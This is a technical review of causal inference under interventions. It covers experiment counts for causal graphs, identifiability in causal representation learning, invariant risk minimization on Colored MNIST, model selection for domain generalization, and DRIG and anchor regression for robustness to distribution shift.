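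Testing every subset of 6,170 genes was impossible, so a standard regression method chose ten candidates for each target, and the procedure tested subsets of up to three. The researchers kept only results with a single predicted cause, so that one deletion was enough to check each. They counted a prediction as correct if deleting the predicted cause pushed the target's activity into the lowest or highest 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of gene pairs meet this standard by chance.

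Eight of the procedure's predictions could be checked against the held-out strains, and six were correct. Random guessing would get fewer than one right on average, and would get more than four right less than once in a thousand attempts. None of the alternative methods got more than two of its eight highest-ranked predictions right.

The success rate depended on the settings. When the researchers accepted models that fitted the data less well, 9 of the procedure's 21 checkable predictions were correct. A slower version of the test got 6 out of 7 right under the same looser standard. Under the strict standard, when the number of predictions was left open, this version made as few as 4, and 3 were correct.

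These numbers are small, and the check cannot distinguish direct causes from indirect ones. Still, each correct prediction was for an intervention absent from training, which is harder than predicting new samples of ordinary yeast. All the training and test interventions were deletions, so the study does not show how well the predictions would hold under a milder change to a gene's activity.

### Counting experiments for a whole causal graph

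Finding the causes of one target is only part of the problem if any variable might cause any other. Eberhardt and Scheines count the experiments needed to find every arrow among N variables. They assume that there are no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no effects that exactly cancel. They also assume that each experiment reveals which variables are truly independent, which in practice would take unlimited data. The following numbers are always enough, and in the worst case necessary:

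| Type of intervention | One per experiment | Several per experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | N − 1 | 1 |
| Hard | N − 1 | log₂(N) + 1 |

For eight variables, this means seven experiments of either type if each contains one intervention, or one soft experiment or four hard ones if each can contain several. The first column has N − 1 because if two variables never receive an intervention and every variable is connected to every other, the data don't determine the direction of the arrow between those two.

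Soft interventions can all take place in one experiment because they leave every arrow in the causal graph intact. In a simplified example, people receive bonuses of random size, education raises income, and income improves health. Education affects health only through income.

Across the whole group, bonus size is unrelated to education. But among people whose total income is 50,000 dollars, those with larger bonuses earned less without them, so they tend to have less education. Larger bonuses go with better health across the whole group, but not among people with the same income. These two patterns show that education is a cause of income and health is an effect. Random changes to other variables would not interfere with this comparison, so an experimenter can change N − 1 variables at once.

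A hard intervention on a variable removes the arrows into it, so the experiment cannot detect them. In an example by Eberhardt and Scheines, A and B both influence C, and an arrow also connects A and B. Randomising C makes it independent of A and B, so the data look the same as if C had no connection to either. The direction of the arrow between A and B also remains unknown. A second experiment that randomises A would show that A influences C.

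Randomising several variables at once removes every arrow between them, so the experimenter has to randomise different sets of variables in different experiments. With eight variables, the experimenter can choose these sets by labelling the variables in binary, from 000 to 111. The first experiment has no interventions and shows which pairs have an arrow between them. The second randomises the four variables whose first digit is 1, and two more do the same for the second and third digits. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them but not the other. If a connected pair is still correlated in that experiment, the arrow runs from the randomised variable to the other. If not, it runs the opposite way.

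The table counts experiments rather than samples, which makes soft interventions look better than they are. Finding arrows with soft interventions takes more tests of whether two variables are related when others are held equal, and these tests have to hold more variables equal at once. Holding six yes-or-no variables equal splits 1,000 people into 64 groups of about 16 each, which makes a weak relationship hard to detect. Hard interventions need fewer such tests, so they reach similar statistical power with less data.

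Soft interventions can fail to identify the causal graph when variables have hidden common causes. Eberhardt and Scheines describe two graphs that differ by one arrow, each with three variables and a hidden common cause behind every pair. Soft interventions on all three variables cannot distinguish these graphs. They still work in simpler cases, such as when only X and Y share a hidden cause. There, a random change to X that also shows up in Y proves that X influences Y. The low count for hard interventions also depends on there being no hidden common causes.

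### When the causal variables are hidden

An agent that sees only camera images has to work out from the pixels which variables there are, such as the position of a cart or the angle of a pole, and how they influence each other. Researchers call this task causal representation learning. They usually write the observation as X = g(Z), where Z contains the hidden causal variables and g is an unknown function, the same in every environment, that turns them into pixels. A model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the variables.

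Hard interventions have the advantage in revealing causes. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023) shows that soft interventions can leave an ambiguity that no number of further soft interventions removes. In its example, z₁ influences z₂, which influences z₃. An alternative description that replaces only z₃, with the sum of z₂ and z₃, produces the same observations in every environment with soft interventions.

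A cart with a pole makes this concrete. Let z₂ be the cart's position and z₃ the position of the pole's tip relative to the cart, so that z₂ + z₃ is the tip's position in the room. The same image fits both descriptions. Assume that the relative position depends on the cart's position through

z₃ = b·z₂ + ε₃

Then the position in the room, v₃, follows

v₃ = (1 + b)·z₂ + ε₃

If a soft intervention changes b from 0.5 to 0.2, it can equally be described as a change from 1.5 to 1.2 in the second equation. The data therefore do not determine which of the two positions is the variable the intervention acted on.

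A hard intervention on z₃ makes the relative position independent of the cart, but the position in the room still depends on the cart. No hard intervention on v₃ could have produced the same data, so this intervention is enough to distinguish z₃ from v₃.

This seems to conflict with the fact that soft interventions can approximate hard ones as closely as one likes. In the cart example, a soft intervention could reduce b to 0.001. But in the second description, the same intervention changes the coefficient to 1.001, which is also a valid soft intervention. Even b = 0 becomes an ordinary coefficient of 1. Knowing that the intervention cut the variable off from its causes rules out the second description, but a learner who knows only that the intervention was soft lacks this information.

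The ambiguity affects only some variables. Jin and Syrgkanis show that a hidden variable may remain mixed with one of its direct causes if that cause also directly influences everything the variable directly influences. In the chain, z₃ influences nothing, so it can be mixed with z₂. But z₂ cannot be mixed with z₁, because z₃ depends directly on z₂ and not on z₁, and replacing z₂ with a mixture would change this dependence. The causal graph can still be recovered exactly.

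*Score-based Causal Representation Learning* proves how much one or two interventions on each hidden variable reveal. The last row of the table below is the result of Jin and Syrgkanis. A "dominant" cause is one that meets the condition just described.

| How the variables produce the observation | Interventions on each variable | What a learner can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly | One hard | The graph, and each variable up to its scale |
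| Linearly | One soft | Which variables are ancestors of which, and each variable mixed with its ancestors |
| Linearly, with sufficiently nonlinear causal relations | One soft | The graph, and each variable mixed with its dominant causes |
| By any smooth, invertible function | Two different hard | The graph, and each variable up to a change of scale that may be nonlinear |
| By any smooth, invertible function | Several soft | The graph, and each variable mixed with its dominant causes |

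With two hard interventions per variable, the learner does not need to know which two environments belong to the same variable. But in every row, each intervention acts on only one hidden variable. Jin and Syrgkanis object that this is hard to arrange when the variables have not yet been identified. Cutting a variable off from its causes, as a hard intervention requires, may also be impossible. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* gives the example of a robot arm whose joints limit each other's range, so trying to set one joint's angle at random may still be a soft intervention.

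Jin and Syrgkanis therefore also study environments that can change all the causal relationships at once. For linear models with noise that is mostly not normally distributed, they can recover the graph, and each variable up to the same ambiguity, from as many sufficiently different environments as there are hidden variables. With soft interventions on one variable at a time, the number of environments needed can grow with the square of the number of variables.

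With enough data, an algorithm based on this result recovered the correct graph in about 80% of 160 simulated models with five, eight or ten hidden variables. The median error was below 1% if mixing with dominant causes did not count as an error. For variables with such causes, the error relative to the true variable was usually much larger, as the theory predicts. The results were also quite sensitive to a threshold the user has to choose.

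### Identifiability and correct predictions

Even a variable that is identifiable in the fullest sense may give wrong predictions under intervention. In the general case in the table, the learner recovers each variable only up to an unknown change of scale, so it might represent the angle θ of a robot's joint as θ³. To predict what happens at θ = 2, a user would then have to enter 8, because entering 2 would give the prediction for an angle of about 1.26. Someone has to calibrate the learned variable before anyone can use it to predict the effect of a particular setting.

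The range of the data also matters. The theorems in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* assume that every combination of values has a positive probability density, and identifiability assumes unlimited data, so the data would eventually show the effect of every value. Real datasets are finite, however, and a standard normal variable falls below -6 or above 6 only about twice in a billion draws. Two models can therefore agree on all the available data and still predict completely different effects for a hard intervention that sets the variable to 10.

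Conversely, some predictions under intervention are possible without identifying any hidden variables. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* shows this for combinations of interventions that the learner has seen only separately. Each intervention replaces one factor of the joint distribution, so the two changes multiply. If p₀ is the probability density of an observation without interventions, and p₁ and p₂ are its densities under two interventions on different variables, its density under both together is

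p₁₂ = p₁ · p₂ / p₀

The unknown function g affects all these densities in the same way, so it cancels out. An image with density 0.2 in the undisturbed environment, 0.1 under the first intervention and 0.4 under the second would therefore have density 0.2 under both interventions together. This formula works only for combinations of interventions already in the data and cannot predict the effect of a new setting for either variable.

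### What an agent's choices reveal about its knowledge

In all these results, a learner uses interventions to discover causes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) instead studies what an agent must already have learned if it keeps choosing well under many different interventions. The agent makes one decision, perhaps after observing some variables, and its payoff depends on that decision and on other variables.

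The interventions apply a fixed function to a variable's value, regardless of the other variables. A constant function gives a hard intervention, while a function that adds an offset gives a soft one. The agent must also handle mixtures, which apply one of several interventions at random.

If the agent chooses optimally under all of these interventions, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that influence the payoff. This holds for almost all models that satisfy the assumptions. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible payoff, an observer can still reconstruct an approximate model, which becomes more accurate as the shortfall shrinks.

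A simple case shows how choices can contain so much information. An agent decides whether to take an umbrella, and gets a payoff of 1 if its choice suits the weather and 0 otherwise. With the air pressure held low, the chance of rain is 80%, so the agent takes the umbrella. If an intervention keeps the weather dry with probability q, which the agent knows, the chance of rain falls to 0.8·(1 − q). An optimal agent stops taking the umbrella when this drops below one half, which happens once q exceeds 0.375. An observer who sees only this switching point can calculate that the original chance of rain was 0.5/(1 − 0.375), or 80%.

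Repeating the exercise at a moderate pressure might move the switching point to q = 0.17, which corresponds to a 60% chance of rain. The observer would then learn that pressure influences the weather. Forcing a barometer's needle to a low reading would not move the switching point.

The result requires the agent to perform well under interventions on the causes of its payoff. An agent that performs well only under changes to the barometer could be ignoring it, and its choices would not show how pressure affects rain. The best decision must also depend on the probabilities, since an agent that should always take an umbrella does not need to know how likely rain is.

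A more restrictive assumption is that the decision affects the payoff only directly, not by changing other variables that affect it. Taking an umbrella does not change the weather, but actions in most reinforcement learning tasks change later states, so the theorem does not cover those tasks. It also concerns what an observer could infer from the agent's choices under every intervention, so it does not establish that a neural network stores the causal model in a recognisable form, or that training in a few environments would produce such a robust agent.

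*General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt, 2025) extended the approach to sequences of actions. If an agent can reach a wide range of goals, including some that take many steps, in an environment whose state it fully observes, then its policy contains enough information to estimate the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The estimates become more accurate as the agent fails less often or masters longer goals. An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have learned such a model. The result concerns robustness to new goals, not to interventions on the environment, and the transition probabilities alone do not show which variables within a state influence which others.

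## Coloured digits and the number of training environments

Recovering a whole causal graph can take many interventions, but a classifier that only has to ignore one false cue may need just two environments. Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, a small image-recognition task, to demonstrate this and to test invariant risk minimization, which later served as a baseline in control tasks. The task is simple enough to calculate in advance what each classification rule should score, which also makes it useful for finding when two environments are too few.

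### The experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues took the handwritten digits of MNIST and prepared each image in three steps:

1. Give the image the label 0 if it shows a digit from 0 to 4, and 1 if it shows a digit from 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with a probability of 25%.
3. Colour the image red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but with probability p use the opposite colour.

The probability p is 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.9 in the test. Nothing else differs between the environments.

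A program that recognises every digit correctly and ignores colour is right 75% of the time in both training environments and in the test. One that uses only colour is right 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments (85% on average), but only 10% of the time in the test. Combining the two cues does not raise training accuracy above 85%, because when they disagree, colour is more often right in both training environments.

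The test is a soft intervention, since the colour still depends on the label. If one codes labels and colours as +1 and −1, the correlation between them is 1 − 2p, which is 0.8 and 0.6 in training and −0.8 in the test. A hard intervention would make the correlation zero:

| How the images get their colour | Type of intervention | Accuracy of colour alone | Accuracy of shape alone |
|---|---|---|---|
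| p = 0.1 (training) | soft | 90% | 75% |
| p = 0.2 (training) | soft | 80% | 75% |
| By the toss of a coin | hard | 50% | 75% |
| All red | hard | 50% | 75% |
| p = 0.9 (test) | soft | 10% | 75% |

The soft intervention is the more severe test here because it can make colour misleading, whereas a hard intervention can only make it useless. In the linear system of Zhang and colleagues, a hard intervention could harm performance without limit because x3 could take any value, but colour has only two possible values and so cannot be set to an extreme one.

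### What the second environment adds

Data from the first environment alone give no reason to avoid relying on colour, which predicts the label better than shape does. Adding the second environment shows that the relationship between colour and label changes. A red image has the label 1 with a probability of 90% in the first environment and 80% in the second, while an image of a digit from 5 to 9 has that label with a probability of 75% in both.

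Invariant risk minimization turns this comparison into a training objective. It divides the predictor into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the image, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. If R^e is the expected error in environment e, the objective is

minimise the sum of R^e(w∘Φ) over all training environments

subject to: w is the best possible classifier for the features Φ in every one of them

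If Φ extracts only the colour, the best classifier for the first environment gives a red image a 90% chance of having the label 1, and the best one for the second gives it an 80% chance, so no single w satisfies the constraint. If Φ extracts the shape, the same w is best in both environments.

Searching for the best w inside the search for Φ is difficult, so Arjovsky and colleagues also propose a penalised form. Here Φ makes the whole prediction, and w is just a number that multiplies it, fixed at 1:

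minimise the sum of R^e(Φ) + λ · (derivative of R^e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²

The derivative is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error in that environment. The weight λ sets how much this condition matters compared with accuracy.

Suppose the error on this task is half the squared difference between prediction and label, with both cues coded as +1 or −1. A predictor that multiplies the colour by c then has the derivative c·(c − r), where r is the correlation between colour and label. This is zero at c = 0.8 in the first environment and at c = 0.6 in the second. At c = 0.7 the derivatives are −0.07 and +0.07, so the predictor is penalised in both environments. A predictor that multiplies the shape by 0.5 is not penalised, because the correlation between shape and label is 0.5 in every environment. But its average error is 0.375, compared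 with 0.255 for the colour predictor with c = 0.7, so λ has to exceed roughly 25 for the shape predictor to have the lower objective.

Arjovsky and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training on the pooled data, known as empirical risk minimization. The accuracies are averages over ten runs:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
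| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Ordinary training scored slightly higher in the training environments than is possible using colour alone, probably because the network memorised some of the images. It scored 17.1% in the test, well below chance. Invariant risk minimization came within about six points of a network that had no colour information, although nobody had specified that colour was the false cue.

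### More false cues than environments

Colored MNIST has only one false cue, but a photograph may have hundreds. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model with any number of false cues. Some features in the model have the same relation to the label in every environment. The false cues are another d features, whose averages depend on the label in a way that differs between environments. The learner observes a mixture of all these features and has unlimited data from E environments.

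If the mixture is linear, the outcome depends on whether the number of environments, E, exceeds the number of spurious features, d. If it does, then, barring coincidences, every useful predictor that satisfies the constraint ignores the spurious features. If E is at most d and the averages of the spurious features in the different environments are linearly independent, some predictor satisfies the constraint while using the spurious features. That predictor also has a lower training error than the best predictor that ignores them, so the objective favours the wrong solution.

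Two environments and two spurious features are enough to see why. Let the label Y be +1 or −1, and let every noise term have variance 1:

Environment 1: A = 3Y + noise, B = Y + noise

Environment 2: A = Y + noise, B = 3Y + noise

Neither A nor B has the same relation to Y in both environments, but their sum is 4Y plus noise with variance 2 in both. The best classifier for A + B is therefore the same in both environments and satisfies the constraint. Suppose the only stable feature is C = Y + noise. The sign of C matches the label 84% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the sign of A + B. If a test environment changes both coefficients to −2, the sign of A + B matches the label only 0.2% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor based entirely on spurious features can beat the best invariant predictor in this way whenever the spurious correlations are strong enough.

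A third environment in which A = 2Y + noise and B = −Y + noise would show that the sum A + B is not stably related to Y, because the sum would be Y plus noise instead of 4Y plus noise. A third environment in which A and B each equal 2Y + noise would not show this, because the sum would still be 4Y plus noise. The number of environments is therefore only a guide, and what matters is how they differ.

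Hard interventions can considerably reduce the number of environments needed. Suppose that the second environment draws A and B at random, independently of the label, with the same noise variance as before. No combination of A and B predicts the label there, so any combination that predicts it in the first environment fails the constraint. Two environments are then enough, however many spurious features there are. This is consistent with the theorem, because the averages in the randomised environment are all zero, and a set of vectors that includes zero is never linearly independent. However, someone must be able to randomise all the spurious features at once, which in photographs usually requires knowing what they are.

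Arjovsky and colleagues had also given a bound for linear problems. For observations with n dimensions and a representation of rank r, it requires about n − r + n/r sufficiently different environments. With two stable features and ten spurious ones, n is 12 and r is 2, so this bound requires 16 environments, while Rosenfeld and colleagues' bound requires 11. Arjovsky and colleagues called their theorem pessimistic because two environments had often been enough in their experiments.

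More environments may not help at all if the predictor can be nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses the spurious features as ordinary training would, except in a region close to the training data, where it does not use them. Almost all training inputs fall in this region, so the penalty is close to zero. With 100 spurious features, for example, such a predictor can match the best invariant one on all but about four in a million training inputs. In a test environment far enough from all the training environments, nearly every input falls outside this region. If the correlations there are also strongly reversed, the predictor is wrong about 97% of the time.

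This proves that a bad solution with almost no penalty exists, but not that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues think this solution will often score better on the objective when there are many spurious features, because using them slightly lowers the error. Training on the whole range of possible environments would solve the problem, but they point out that ordinary training should then work just as well.

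### When two environments suffice

Stronger assumptions can greatly reduce the number of environments needed. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reduces Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and proves that any two environments with different values of p are enough to identify all the invariant predictors. There are only two such predictors, one that uses shape alone and one that ignores the image.

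The proof relies on the small number of possible inputs. Two bits allow four inputs, and a representation matters only through which inputs it maps to the same value. There are only 15 such groupings, and one cannot adjust a grouping gradually until two environments happen to agree, as one can with the weights on A and B. Almost any two environments are likewise enough for any finite set of inputs if the probabilities are an analytic function of the environment's parameters, meaning a function whose values on any small interval determine it everywhere. Continuity alone is not enough, because the environments could follow one pattern up to some parameter value and another beyond it, and even infinitely many training environments from the first range would not reveal the second pattern.

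These results concern the original constraint. The penalised form only checks whether rescaling the predictions would help, and some predictors that use colour pass this check in every environment. The example has cleaner labels than Colored MNIST, with 10% wrong instead of 25%, and training environments with p = 0.2 and p = 0.25. With a weight of a on shape and b on colour, the derivative is

a² + b² + 2ab·s·r − a·s − b·r

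where s = 0.8 is the correlation of shape with the label and r is that of colour. Setting a = 0.625 makes 2·a·s equal to 1, so the two terms that contain r cancel. The remaining terms cancel when b is about 0.33. This predictor therefore incurs no penalty for any value of p, although it clearly depends on colour. It also has a lower training error than shape alone, so the penalised form selects it when λ is very large. At p = 0.9 its error is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for shape alone. All three still choose the same label for every image, so the damage is to their confidence and not to their accuracy.

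Adding more environments with p below 0.28 does not change the outcome, because the method switches to shape only if the average p in training lies between about 0.29 and 0.71. Adding a single environment with randomly coloured digits, which is a hard intervention, would raise the average from 0.225 to 0.32, and the method would then switch to shape. In the original Colored MNIST, the 25% of wrong labels make the task look harder, but they also prevent this failure, because shape is then too weakly correlated with the label for any real value of b to satisfy the equation.

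Sampling error causes a different problem. In an example with three environments, the researchers changed each probability by at most 0.005 to imitate the small deviations of real samples. The only predictor that still satisfied the condition exactly was the one that always outputs zero. In practice, λ must therefore be large enough to discourage the use of colour, but small enough that the predictor can still use other features.

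The environments must also differ in the right respect. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) uses another version of coloured MNIST, with two labels and two colours for each label. The paper reports experiments with four environments in which each label had a fixed colour, and then with two in which the colours of each label appeared in ratios of 60:40 and 40:60. Invariant risk minimization never outperformed ordinary training. If no colour belonged to both labels, as the description suggests, colour identified the label perfectly in every environment, so comparing the environments could not expose colour as a false cue.

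A predictor can ignore false cues without representing the true causes separately. In *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) consider hard interventions of any strength on all the hidden variables that might cause a target. They prove that only one predictor minimises the worst-case error, but that many sets of hidden variables are compatible with it.

### Choosing a model without the test environment

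The usual way to choose λ and the other settings of the network is to set aside part of the training data and keep the settings with the highest accuracy on it. This fails on Colored MNIST because the training data come from environments in which colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time, so it favours networks that rely on colour. Arjovsky and colleagues instead tried random settings and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* objects that this gave their method a considerable advantage over ordinary training, whose settings they had chosen arbitrarily.

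Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much the choice matters. They used each of the three environments as the test in turn and trained on the other two. For every method they tried 20 random combinations of settings and selected the best in three different ways. The average test accuracies on Colored MNIST were:

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization |
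|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Invariant risk minimization had an advantage of almost 12 points when the researchers could consult the test environment, but almost none otherwise. Leaving out a training environment works badly here because it leaves only one to train on, and a single environment cannot show that colour is unreliable.

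The 52% for ordinary training averages very different results across the three test environments, so it does not mean that the network was guessing. When the test environment is the one with p = 0.9, a network that follows colour gets about 10%. In the other two cases, one training environment has p = 0.9 and the other has a low p, so the correlations largely cancel in the pooled data and shape becomes the better cue. The expected accuracy is then 75% in each of these two cases, and the average over all three is 53%.

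Across seven image datasets, nine methods and 45,900 trained networks, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three selection rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its settings. They also recommend that researchers label any result that relied on the test environment for this choice, and limit how often they consult that environment. Six of the seven datasets lack the reversed correlation that Colored MNIST was built to contain, so the study does not show that comparing environments is useless.

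### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later methods often start from a different kind of invariance. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2025) assumes that the label causes the observation, as a disease causes the shadows on an X-ray. Its method first learns a representation that may contain information about the environment, then a second one whose distribution given the label should be the same in every environment. In Colored MNIST, shape satisfies this condition but colour does not. Arjovsky and colleagues had already noted that matching features separately for each label could solve their task, but would fail if the mix of digits changed between environments.

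Behnam and Wang treat hard and soft interventions within one framework and evaluate their method on both. They report an accuracy of about 99% on their version of coloured MNIST. On the original task, even someone who knew the value of p could not exceed 90%, so their version must use cleaner labels or a different way of scoring, and the figure is not comparable with the 66.9% of Arjovsky and colleagues. On Camelyon17, a collection of medical images, they report 84.4%, compared with 65.5% for the best alternative. The Camelyon17 result is more informative about real changes between environments, though nobody controlled whether those changes were hard or soft.

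The same researchers' *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* addresses the problem that different causal structures call for different invariances. It considers three conditions:

- For each label, the representation has the same distribution in every environment.
- For each value of the representation, the label has the same distribution in every environment.
- The representation has the same distribution in every environment, whatever the label.

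In Colored MNIST, shape satisfies all three conditions. Colour satisfies only the third, because about half the images are red in every environment, so a method that relied on that condition alone could keep the false cue. The 2026 method learns which condition a predictive representation can satisfy, and the paper reports that it outperforms methods with a fixed condition on Colored MNIST. The method formally needs only two environments, but it assumes that they differ in the distributions of images, of images given the label, and of labels given the image.

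## Noise interventions of limited strength and the test shifts they prepare for

Ignoring colour helps in Colored MNIST because the test reverses the relationship between colour and label. If the test had changed that relationship only slightly, ignoring colour would have made predictions worse. Most real changes lie between these cases, and for linear prediction one can calculate how a predictor's error grows with the size of the change.

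The causal predictor and ordinary least squares are suited to opposite extremes of test shift. The causal predictor uses only the direct causes of the target, each with its true coefficient. According to Bühlmann's *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018), it has the lowest worst-case error when environments may change the other variables as strongly as they like, but may not act directly on the target or alter how it depends on its causes. Ordinary least squares has the lowest error when nothing changes. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues point out in *Anchor regression* (2018) that the causal predictor can be much less accurate than least squares on unchanged data, and that real perturbations are seldom arbitrarily strong.

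### Between least squares and the causal predictor

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose a method that covers the range between the two. They call it DRIG, for "distributional robustness via invariant gradients". It assumes a linear model in which only the noise differs between environments:

Z^e = B·Z^e + ε^e

Here Z^e contains the covariates X (the variables available for prediction) and the target Y in environment e. The matrix B contains the causal coefficients, which are the same in every environment. The training interventions are therefore soft interventions on the noise terms, and they may change even the noise of Y. The noise terms may correlate with one another, which allows for hidden common causes.

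Environment 0 is a reference with the weakest noise. If R^e(b) is the mean squared error in environment e of a linear predictor with coefficients b, DRIG minimises

R^0(b) + γ · Σ ω_e · (R^e(b) − R^0(b))

where the weights ω_e add up to 1. The sum measures how much worse the predictor does on average than in the reference environment, and γ sets how much this matters. At γ = 0, the method is least squares on the reference environment. At γ = 1, the terms in R^0 cancel, which leaves least squares on the pooled data. As γ grows further, the solution approaches the causal predictor, provided that the training interventions reach every covariate in enough different ways and leave Y and the hidden variables alone.

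An example by Shen and colleagues has one covariate, X = ε_X, and the target Y = 2·X + ε_Y. Both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5 because of a hidden common cause. A second training environment adds independent noise to X with mean 0.5 and variance 1, so the average square of the added noise is 1.25. With equal weights for the two environments, the slope that DRIG selects is

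b = 2 + 0.5/(1 + 0.625·γ)

This is 2.5 at γ = 0, 2.31 at γ = 1 and 2.12 at γ = 5, and it approaches the causal value of 2 as γ grows.

The method can find b = 2 because this is the only slope at which the average of X·(Y − b·X) is the same in both environments. That average is 0.5 + (2 − b) in the reference environment and 0.5 + 2.25·(2 − b) in the other. Invariant risk minimization would look for a slope that is best in both environments, but none exists, since the best slope is 2.5 in the reference environment and about 2.2 in the other.

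### The cost of safety against unlimited interventions

The table shows the mean squared error of four predictors when a test adds noise to X. The strength of a test is the average square of this added noise divided by the average square of the noise added in the second training environment.

| Test strength | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 5 | Causal predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
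| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 1.53 | 1.08 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3.88 | 1.97 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

In the first three rows, the causal predictor has a larger error than at least one of the others because it does not use the information that X provides about ε_Y through the hidden common cause. A slope of 2.5 uses this information and reduces the error by a quarter in the reference environment. When added noise accounts for most of the variation in X, X provides little information about ε_Y, and the extra 0.5 in the slope multiplies the added noise.

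Each of the four predictors is the best in one of the rows, so the tester's choice of strength determines which one does best. If the strength has no limit, every slope other than 2 has an infinite worst-case error, so the test can only favour the causal predictor and doesn't show which predictor would do best under the changes that actually occur. The same problem arose in the linear system of Zhang and colleagues, where the value at which the tester fixed x3 determined the error. It would be fairer to state a limit in advance or report the error over a range of strengths, as Shen and colleagues do.

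Even the causal predictor is robust only to interventions on the covariates. In a second example, Shen and colleagues also intervene on Y, adding noise that is positively correlated with the noise added to X. As γ grows, DRIG's slope approaches 2.12 instead of 2. In tests with the same pattern of added noise, this slope has a lower error than the causal slope at every intervention strength.

### Which test shifts the theorem covers

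For any predictor b, the prediction error is a weighted sum of the noise terms:

Y − b·X = w·ε^e

The weights w depend on b and B but not on the environment. The mean squared error is therefore wᵀ·S^e·w, where S^e contains the average products of the noise terms in environment e. (On its diagonal are the average squares, which combine the variance with the square of the mean.) Substituting this into the objective gives

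wᵀ · [S^0 + γ · Σ ω_e · (S^e − S^0)] · w

This is exactly the error in a test environment whose noise has the matrix in brackets as its average products. If v is the noise in the test, then DRIG minimises the worst-case error over all v that satisfy

E[v·vᵀ] ≼ S^0 + γ · Σ ω_e · (S^e − S^0)

The symbol ≼ means that the limit applies in every direction, so no weighted sum of the test noise terms can have a larger average square than the matrix on the right allows. The test noise may be as strong as the reference noise plus γ times the average excess in training. Raising γ raises the limit only in directions where the noise in some training environment exceeded the reference noise, because the average excess is zero in all other directions.

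In the one-covariate example, γ = 5 covers tests up to a strength of 2.5. Beyond that limit, the predictor still has a lower error than the causal one up to a strength of 5.8.

### Training noise in only one direction

The importance of direction shows up with two covariates. Suppose that

Y = X₁ + X₂ + ε_Y

and that X₁, X₂ and ε_Y each have variance 1 in the reference environment. The two covariates are independent of each other, but each has a correlation of 0.5 with ε_Y because of hidden causes. The second training environment adds independent noise with variance 8 to X₁ and leaves X₂ alone. With equal weights for the environments, DRIG's coefficients are

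coefficient of X₁ = 1 + 0.5/(1 + 4·γ)

coefficient of X₂ = 1.5

The second coefficient does not depend on γ. The mean squared errors are:

| Predictor | Coefficients | No intervention | Noise with variance 100 added to X₁ | Noise with variance 100 added to X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.50 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| γ = 1 | 1.1 and 1.5 | 0.66 | 1.66 | 25.7 |
| γ = 6 | 1.02 and 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 25.7 |
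| Causal | 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At γ = 6, the predictor withstands a test intervention on X₁ far stronger than any in training, but the same intervention on X₂ raises its error to about 35 times the original value. If the training environment also adds independent noise with variance 8 to X₂, both coefficients become 1.02 at γ = 6, and the error is about 1.00 in either test.

A direction can involve more than one variable. If training only ever adds the same random amount to both covariates, the guarantee does not cover a test that raises one and lowers the other, even though both varied in training.

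No other method could fully make up for the missing direction using the same data. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) shows that the lowest achievable worst-case error levels off as test shifts grow within the training directions, but keeps growing in proportion to the strength of shifts in new directions. When shifts in new directions are large, the best strategy is not to use those directions for prediction. In the example, this means giving X₂ a coefficient of zero, which guards against the worst causal effect that the training data allow. But because X₂ does influence Y, the error in the last column would rise to more than 100.

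The same predictor can also be tested under a hard intervention, although it was trained on soft ones. Setting X₁ to 10 gives an error of 0.79 at γ = 6, slightly more than the 0.77 for added noise with variance 100. The error is higher because the hard intervention also cuts the link between X₁ and its hidden cause, so X₁ no longer provides evidence about ε_Y. The theorem therefore does not cover the hard intervention at any γ, although the error is almost the same. Setting X₂ to 10 gives an error of about 26, so the choice of variable matters far more for this predictor than whether the intervention is soft or hard.

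### Shifts in means and changes in variance

DRIG extends anchor regression, the method of Rothenhäusler and colleagues. An anchor is a variable that causes differences within the data and has no causes in the model, such as the location or the experimental batch. The method divides the prediction error into a part that a linear function of the anchor can predict and a remainder, and minimises

average square of the remainder + γ · average square of the part predicted by the anchor

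At γ = 0, anchor regression amounts to removing the anchor's linear influence from all the variables before fitting. At γ = 1, it is least squares. As γ grows, it approaches instrumental variables regression, which estimates causal effects from variation that an outside variable produces.

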